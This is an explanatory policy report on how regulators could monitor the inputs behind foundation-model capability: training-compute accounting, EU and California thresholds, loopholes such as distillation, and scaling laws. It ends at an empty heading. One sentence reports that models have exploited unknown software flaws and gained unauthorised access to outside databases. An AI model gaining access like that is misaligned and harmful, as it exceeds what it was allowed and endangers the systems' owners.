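# Monitoring the technical drivers of foundation model capability for regulatory purposes

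## What drives a model's capability, and why would a regulator track it?

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be used for many tasks, from translation to programming. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The equivalent term in European Union law is "general-purpose AI model".

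The technical drivers of a foundation model's capability are the amount of computation used in training, the training data, and the developer's choice of design and training methods. Regulators care about these drivers partly because a developer knows several of them before there is a model to test. California and the European Union already use the amount of training computation to decide which models their rules for advanced AI cover.

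### How developers make a foundation model

A model is a very large set of numbers (its parameters) combined in a fixed arrangement (its architecture). Training sets the values of the parameters. Most leading models use the transformer architecture, in which a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each part of the input gets at each point.

Developers begin by collecting text, image and audio data from across the internet. They then filter out duplicates and harmful material and convert the rest into a form the model can process. They split text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word.

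Pretraining comes next. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples, the parameters hold broad information about language and the world. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

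Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. It is easy to confuse with chip speed, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which at 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount above which California's law applies.

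Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is unrefined. Post-training makes it more useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied.

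Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

A model's capability can change after training ends. Running a trained model, called inference, also takes computation. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and giving them more inference compute often improves their answers. Developers also add scaffolding, software that supplies a memory, a web browser or other tools, so that the model can carry out long tasks as an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. Rules based only on the size of a training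 run can miss these improvements.

### Drivers, capabilities and risks

Policy debates often conflate what went into a model, what the model can do, and what harm might follow. It helps to distinguish these, and to distinguish a driver of capability from the indicator used to track it. For example, the quality of training data is a driver, but a token count is an indicator that measures only the quantity of data. Two developers could report the same token count even if one trained on carefully checked textbooks and the other on scraped advertising, and their models would probably differ in capability.

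One example of a capability is finding security flaws in an unfamiliar program. Its drivers would include a large amount of program code in the training data, reinforcement learning on programming tasks with checkable answers, and a lot of compute. In one competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By November 2026, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

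A model's risk depends on more than its capability, since the same skill that helps a maintainer repair a program can help a criminal break into it. How much harm results depends on who has access to the model, which requests its safeguards block, and how quickly maintainers fix the flaws it finds. Records of the training run don't contain this information.

Heim and Koessler link training compute to risk in several steps. More training compute lowers a model's error in predicting data, and lower error tends to go with greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or has the wrong goals, and because people rely on it more heavily, its ordinary failures also do more harm. Each step is a tendency with exceptions, and the exceptions accumulate, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale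 harm. They still favour using it in regulation.

### Four families of indicator

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* explains why a model's capability depends on several inputs together. Training data determines what information is available to learn. The architecture and the training objective determine how much of that information the model extracts, and the computer systems limit what is achievable in practice. The indicators available to a regulator fall into roughly the same groups.

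| Family | Examples | When the developer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Training compute; number of parameters; number of training tokens | Estimate before training, final figures at the end |
| Training data | Sources; share of program code; share of synthetic (machine-generated) data | Largely before pretraining, with additions during post-training |
| Architecture | Dense or sparse design; kinds of input and output, such as text or images | Before pretraining |
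| Methodology | Training stages and objectives; use of reinforcement learning; use of distillation | Plan before training, final form shortly before release, with later updates |

A dense model uses all its parameters for every input, while a sparse model uses only a small subset. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore need very different amounts of computation, which is one reason to record architecture as well as scale.

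Inference compute does not fit the table well. It belongs with methodology because developers train models to use it, but a customer can increase it months after training ends. A figure from the developer's files would cover only the settings the developer tried.

Researchers who grade companies on openness have drawn up similar lists. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a scorecard of what developers disclose, had 32 indicators on how a model is built, including ten on data, seven on compute and four on methods. The list has since changed with the technology, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes sources of synthetic data, which have become more important as developers build more elaborate reinforcement learning into training.

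### What monitoring is for

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for monitoring AI systematically. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but learn about AI by consulting experts from time to time, which is slow and haphazard. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating that measurement to track changes.

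Most of the proposal's examples concerned finished systems and published research: bias in commercial facial recognition, scores on standard tests, and counts of papers. It gave less space to inputs, which it included on the grounds that growth in compute or datasets can give an earlier warning than test scores. It recommended that governments start with small pilot projects, each serving a department's existing policy need, to avoid creating a measurement office whose figures never reached a decision. It also assumed that governments would have no more access to company information than an ordinary customer.

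That restraint became harder to keep as companies published less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, architecture, training compute and how its dataset was built, citing competition and safety. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adopted Whittlestone and Clark's definitions but proposed stronger powers for the British government. The institute noted that private trackers such as the research group Epoch depended on what developers chose to publish, and so missed unreleased models. A government could make standard reporting compulsory and require cloud companies to share information on compute use. The institute also wanted the government to ask developers for notice of large training runs. It favoured tracking compute because data and talent are much harder to monitor, but it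 warned that compute could become less informative if architectures changed, models became more specialised or training became more efficient, and the warning about efficiency has held up especially well.

A regulator can use this information in several ways, most immediately to decide whom a law covers. Rules for the most capable models need a way to identify those models, preferably without making small firms with modest models prove that the rules don't apply to them.

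Regulators can also track a model's inputs to get early notice of dangerous capabilities. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for keeping governments able to restrain AI development, describes a case in which a developer trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model before officials know it exists. Its proposed remedy includes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Reports on capabilities alone would leave gaps because, according to the paper, standard tests often miss important abilities. Officials can at least use a record of inputs to decide where to look more closely.

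Monitoring over time also reveals trends that a single report can't show. Whittlestone and Clark imagined a government that discovers AI tools for attacking computer systems are developing much faster than tools for defending them, and shifts research money in response. Records of who controls large amounts of compute would show which companies a regulator needs to deal with and whether that group is growing.

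Finally, regulators need to know when their own rules have gone out of date. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation then in force or in draft assumed that ever larger pretraining runs were the main source of new capability, and that recent events had undermined this assumption. It suggests also monitoring data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation. This seems right even where only one indicator has legal force, because an agency that tracked only pretraining compute could see it level off while models improved quickly, and would have no figures to explain why.

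### What makes a good indicator

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) includes tests that can be used to assess how a regulation defines the models it covers. The act defines a "frontier model" by its training compute, and the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update that definition, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the definition will apply, how complex that determination is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

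These tests closely match the ones in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that the state's governor convened after vetoing an earlier bill. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. The tests have a practical purpose, because a developer that learns only after release that a law covers it can hardly go back and handle its training data as the law required. Training compute suits this purpose well because developers estimate it in advance for their budgets. Capability evaluations test what the finished model can do, so their results come only after development, and user numbers come later still.

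Simplicity matters because disputes over measurement stall implementation. Even compute is only partly simple to measure. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that it had no standard measurement method and that people disagreed over whether to include post-training.

The working group cited New York as a warning about verification. An earlier AI policy there let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and widespread "null compliance" followed. Outsiders can repeat an evaluation, and data centre operators can see how much compute a customer uses, but outsiders may have no way to see how large a training dataset is.

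An indicator also needs to predict what a model can do, or it could pass all of these tests and still be nearly useless. A company's head count is known in advance, simple and fairly easy to check, but the working group advised against relying on it because small organisations can build highly influential models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. California's law addresses predictive power indirectly, through the aim that the definition should cover models "at the frontier" and reflect the scientific literature. However, predictive power conflicts with the other tests. Heim and Koessler judge that capability evaluations and direct estimates of risk track danger better than compute does, but these are harder to carry out and come later, so the two argue for compute as a first filter.

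The remaining test is whether a measure is hard to game, meaning that a developer cannot improve the reported number without changing what it represents. Heim and Koessler think compute is fairly hard to game, since a developer who cuts it to stay under a limit will generally end up with a weaker model. Distillation is an obvious worry, because the student model gains abilities produced by someone else's computation.

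The rules for counting computation can also create gaps. An analysis in Lawfare considers companies that fine-tune openly downloadable models. If only their own computation counts, application developers such as Cursor and Harvey could offer abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight. If the original developer's computation counts too, Airbnb might become a "frontier developer" by adapting the Chinese model Qwen for customer service. The Department of Technology can recommend a fix, but the legislature would have to enact it. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, and replaced it with the annual report.

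## How is training compute measured?

Developers estimate training compute either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. For most models, the two estimates differ by less than a factor of two. Disagreement over what to count can affect the total more. Developers now use compute for reinforcement learning and generating data as well as for pretraining, and some start from another company's model.

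### Counting from the architecture

The architecture method uses a short formula: training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. In the backward pass, the training algorithm calculates how the error depends on each parameter. It also calculates how the error depends on the values passed between layers, so that it can carry the correction back to earlier layers. Each of these calculations takes about two more operations per parameter, which brings the total to six. If the developer freezes some parameters, the algorithm can skip the first backward calculation for them, which reduces their total to four.

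Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is no longer near the frontier, but Meta published enough about it to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula omits the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. This makes little difference for Llama. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the formula's result with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP and found a gap of about 6%. Meta used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and much longer ones for only about 5% of it. A developer that trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed count.

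The formula also shows why parameter count is a poor substitute for training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include worked examples for eight small models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Another has 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the larger model.

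### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, their peak speed in FLOP per second, and the share of that peak they achieved, which engineers call utilisation. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish.

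For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% of peak speed, and at 40% the total is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 16% more than the architecture method gives. Attention accounts for some of the difference, and the chip-hours may include work outside pretraining. The hardware estimate also depends heavily on utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which for Llama would give 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 45% more than the architecture method. A developer that has measured its utilisation can estimate compute from hardware much more accurately than one that has guessed it.

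Erben, Negele and colleagues compared the methods for 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. An annex to the study specifies the harmonic mean instead, but for Llama both means are about 4.1 × 10²⁵.

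A developer can use the architecture formula before training starts, and can apply it separately to each stage of training. The hardware method doesn't require the developer to reveal its architecture or the size of its dataset, and it captures unusual training techniques without a special formula. However, each exemption in a counting rule makes the hardware method harder to use, because when the same chips handle countable and exempt work at once, their usage records don't show how much compute went to each.

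### Models that use only some of their parameters

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token to a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 is above or below that threshold depending on which parameter count the formula uses.

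| Model and method | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, architecture | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B, hardware | 30.84 million chip-hours at 40% of peak | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3, active parameters | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3, all parameters | 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |

The active count is the right one because an expert performs no operations on tokens it does not receive. The hardware also rules out the all-parameter figure. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia H800 chips. Even running without pause at their full 8-bit speed of nearly 2,000 trillion FLOP per second, those chips could have performed only 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the all-parameter figure. The active-parameter figure requires about 17% of the chips' 8-bit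 peak, or 35% of their 16-bit peak, which is plausible for a run that mixed the two formats.

Number formats can cause a further error. A chip can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so a developer that measures utilisation against the peak speed for one format and multiplies it by the peak speed for the other will get a compute figure that is wrong by a factor of about two. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, as do the other main proposals for counting rules.

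The Commission's guidelines limit the formula to some dense models and define its parameter term as the total number of parameters. A careless reader could wrongly apply that definition to mixture-of-experts models. For models the formula doesn't cover, the provider can use the Commission's more general rule, which multiplies the number of passes during training by the operations in each pass. For DeepSeek-V3, the operations in each pass depend on the active parameters rather than the total.

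### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what this includes. The Commission gave more detail in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

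For the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission generally requires providers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For models that do not pose systemic risk, it uses a narrower definition that covers only compute directly contributing to parameter updates. The same model can therefore have two correct training-compute figures, depending on the legal question.

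The Commission lets providers exclude some compute from the cumulative total. They can leave out compute used for evaluations, for red-teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), and for research that improves the model only through what people learned from it. They can also leave out compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning.

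Providers may use any estimation method they judge to be accurate within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. The gap between the two Llama estimates falls within this margin. The margin matters mainly near a threshold. For example, a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵ and still be within it. The annex contains no separate rule for such cases.

### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

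According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so it mattered little how developers counted the rest. It matters more now because post-training can take a larger share. Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that it accounted for about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025.

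Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to count because the model generates attempts at a task and is then trained on the scored results. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it, but the model may generate far more tokens than it is trained on. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on one trillion of them. Generation takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training takes 6 × 10²³. A count limited to parameter updates would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

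An extreme case is AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹. Erben, Negele and colleagues would count the search, because they propose to include any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning also qualify, since they are tailored to what it can do at that moment and would be less useful to another model. The Commission's annex has no specific entry for reinforcement learning, but its general rule seems to cover both the attempts and the updates.

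Synthetic data is more contentious. The Commission counts the forward passes used to generate it, including those for rejected samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count all 100. But developers need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because they may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. They can also exclude failed data-generation experiments whose results they discard. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish a rejected sample from a failed experiment.

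An industry submission on the draft guidelines, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission not to count the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute. It argued that developers rarely train the final model on all the data they generate, and that they cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep. Erben, Negele and colleagues also preferred to exclude reusable synthetic data, partly because a company that makes its own data would otherwise report more compute than one that buys the same data. They acknowledged that the recital points towards including it.

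The practical objection seems weaker for data that a developer generates with its own model. The developer knows the model's active parameter count and can log the tokens, so it can estimate the compute used to generate the data as twice the product of the two. A developer that obtains data through another company's paid service usually doesn't know the size of that company's model, so its estimate could be little better than a guess.

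### The teacher in distillation

In distillation, the teacher model uses compute when its developer trains it and again when it generates outputs for the student. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Under its rule on synthetic data, the compute used to generate the outputs would still count, unless the outputs are publicly accessible. Erben, Negele and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training and count the generation of outputs when the teacher no longer changes.

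*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) makes the same division for carbon accounting and compares it to recycled aluminium. A manufacturer counts the energy needed to reprocess the metal, while the original smelter's emissions stay with the first product. The comparison works well for emissions, because counting the smelter again for every recycled can would inflate the total. A regulator that uses compute to find capable models has less reason to worry about double counting, because it isn't adding up compute across models.

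The excluded compute, which was used to train the teacher, is also very large. Generating one trillion tokens for a student with Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 2% of the compute Meta used to train the model. A developer could train a large teacher, keep it in-house, and release a much smaller student that is nearly as capable and stays under the threshold. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute to close this gap, though he accepts that tracing it would be difficult. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) also treat distillation as a loophole, alongside fine-tuning, inference and the expansion of existing models.

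As a compromise, regulators could count the teacher's training compute only when the same company made both models. That company would have the figures, and it is the one that could use the gap deliberately. The rule would still not cover a student of another company's model.

### Failed runs and merged models

Developers try out many versions of a model and abandon most of them. The Commission excludes this exploratory research from training compute, and Erben, Negele and colleagues exclude discarded branches. The argument for excluding this work is that the abandoned parameters are not in the final model. If regulators counted it, a lab that made compute-intensive mistakes would report more compute than an efficient lab with an identical model.

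A merged model includes parameters from every source model. A developer can make one by averaging the parameters of several models or by using existing models as the experts in a new mixture-of-experts model. The Commission requires the provider to include the compute that went into the combined parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues largely agree for averaged models but would count the compute for a shared starting model only once.

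If a developer combines ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the Commission would add the figures to get 10²⁶. Erben, Negele and colleagues would instead use the largest single figure, 10²⁵, arguing that the combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's approach guards better against this, but it may overstate what the merged model can do.

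### Industry principles and their critics

There is no standard method for measuring training compute, so the industry submission asked the Commission's AI Office to support international work on one. It also asked the Office to accept, until a standard exists, any robust estimate if the developer can explain how they reached it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* that developers choose between the architecture and hardware methods according to context. Under its principles, developers could ignore approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. They would leave out discarded branches, and would add together the compute of separate models only if they had trained the models together for at least part of the process. A chatbot and an independently trained safety filter would therefore count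 as two models. If several versions of one foundation model exceeded a threshold, the developer would report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months.

The Forum would also exclude recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the 6 in the formula to 8.

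Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to much of this. They argue that context-dependent methods, the requirement of joint training, and the exemptions for recomputation and discarded branches would let developers avoid disclosing substantial parts of their work to regulators. Their seven principles for accounting rules would let developers use reasonable estimates and exclude the cost and compute behind existing open resources, but would require itemised reports. Governments would set independent thresholds for cost and compute, and regularly update both the thresholds and the accounting standards.

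Their objection is stronger for discarded branches than for recomputation. Recomputation can increase the operation count by up to a third without making the model more capable, so including it would make compute a worse indicator of capability. With discarded branches, however, a developer could train a strong model, use it to generate training data, and then describe the model as an abandoned experiment. The Commission would count the compute used to generate the data but not the compute used to train the model that produced it, which recreates the distillation problem inside a single company.

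These disputes would matter less if developers reported the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning, data generation and any teacher model separately. A regulator could then calculate the total under whichever rule it preferred, and revise earlier totals if the rule changed.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Fine-tuning usually takes little compute compared with the original training. Erben, Negele and colleagues estimate that Meta's own supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1% of pretraining. A company that adapts an open model would often use even less, so its compute total depends mainly on whether it also has to count the original developer's compute.

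In the EU, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider of the modified model only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that exceeds this threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

California's SB 53 is less clear. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Curl thinks this probably requires a fine-tuner to count the base model's pretraining compute. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, likewise advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified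 and to estimate its cumulative compute.

The act's definition of a developer supports a narrower reading. According to the text on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, a frontier developer is a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Those words appear to refer to the person's own compute. If so, the phrase about later fine-tuning would stop an original developer from splitting its work into stages and reporting only the first.

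Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The broad reading counts both, so the company's total is 2.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP and it is a frontier developer. The narrow reading counts only the fine-tuning, which is one-fiftieth of the threshold. The narrow reading fits the wording of the developer definition better and matches Casper and colleagues' principle that developers should not count existing open resources, but it leaves a gap in oversight of application developers such as Cursor and Harvey.

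The broad reading is also hard to apply in practice because the fine-tuner may not know the base model's compute. Curl points out, for example, that Alibaba did not disclose the figure for its Qwen models. The fine-tuner can apply the architecture formula if it knows the active parameters and the number of training tokens, but the result will leave out reinforcement learning and synthetic data unless the original developer has reported those too.

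Curl proposes that California count compute cumulatively but limit the definition of a frontier developer to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exclude Airbnb but still cover Google and Microsoft. Officials would then have to decide what counts as a substantial AI business, which is harder to measure than compute.

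## How well do compute, parameters and token counts predict what a model can do?

Compute, parameters and tokens together predict a model's average error on text very accurately. They predict benchmark scores less accurately. Scores clearly rise with scale across models that differ a thousandfold in size, but two models with the same compute can score very differently, and some skills have appeared at a scale that nobody forecast.

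### The scaling law for loss

A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss means better predictions.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. They advised a developer with ten times more compute to make its model 5.5 times larger but to use only 1.8 times more tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

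loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other values come from the fit. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. Because these two terms are added together, a developer who increases only the parameters or only the tokens leaves the other term unchanged.

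The original fit contained errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours and positions of points in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had noticeably biased the predictions. The original values implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected values imply about 20, which agrees with two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues had used. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), also supported the original advice on balancing parameters and tokens. The corrected formula is:

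loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has a parameter penalty of 0.081 and a token penalty of 0.075, which gives a loss of 1.974. Training it takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. With ten times the compute, a developer could increase both inputs by the square root of ten, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The penalties would fall to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss to 1.921.

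The extra compute removes a third of the avoidable loss but less than 3% of the total loss. The geometric mean probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model of this first size, with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

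Scaling laws thus gave developers a way to plan a large run from small ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, noted that loss curves had held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they studied skills that did not follow such curves. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't show whether a model lowered it by learning to punctuate or by learning chemistry.

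### Predicting benchmark scores from scale

One way to predict skills is to plot benchmark scores against training compute and fit an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, climbs and levels off near a perfect score. David Owen of Epoch AI did this with public models from several developers. However, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into skill, so their models may not lie on a single curve.

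Ruan and colleagues instead looked for patterns in the scores. They collected results for 77 pretrained models from 21 families on benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and one of them, which they interpreted as general capability, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this general factor rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the line differed from family to family.

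They then fitted curves to 47 models that had used up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On four tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, predictions based on the underlying factors were accurate, while those based on compute alone had much larger squared errors. They also published predictions for future models, which were also accurate when checked four months later against 20 new ones, including Llama 3.1 405B. They used a similar method to predict GPT-4's performance on two benchmarks for AI agents from the scores of weaker models.

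The method mostly predicts a model's performance on difficult skills from its performance on easier ones, so someone has to test the model first. A regulator could use it before a model is trained only if the developer is scaling up a familiar training recipe, because officials can then estimate the recipe's efficiency from the developer's smaller models.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP, five times as much. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's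 developers had suggested that its architecture might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, which has a similar architecture, later did better than chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues that such jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a benchmark asks for a sum with a five-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 95%, to 77%. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score. When the researchers measured how much of the answer was correct, performance rose gradually with model size.

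Wei and colleagues had similarly found that, on six tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the correct answer improved even while accuracy stayed near chance. However, they could not use that improvement to predict where accuracy would jump. They also noted that jumps occur on classification tasks, where partial credit isn't an issue.

Later experiments suggest that the metric is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports results on 12 datasets for more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, that the researchers trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Scores improved from the start on eight datasets, but on the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold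 remained when the researchers scored the exams on a continuous measure, the probability given to the right answer. The Brier score, another continuous measure, did improve before the threshold, although Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always reflect progress on the task.

Chance may also play a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition that differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as the starting parameters. When the models were tested on sums of unfamiliar length, their scores fell into two distinct groups, even under a continuous metric. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore mistake a small chance difference for a sudden effect of scale.

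Researchers also disagree over what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises a test that requires the gap between the best and worst scores to be 100 times the median gap between consecutive scores. Four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fail this test, although most people would call the last step sudden.

Much of this debate matters less for regulation than for theory. A program that exploits a security flaw either works or fails, so an all-or-nothing score may be the right way to judge harm. The gradual improvement that such a score hides helps officials only if someone measures it in time. Ruan and colleagues offer some hope that this is possible. They studied dozens of models instead of a handful and found that several supposed jumps were steep S-curves, whose rise they could often predict from models that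 scored only slightly above chance.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

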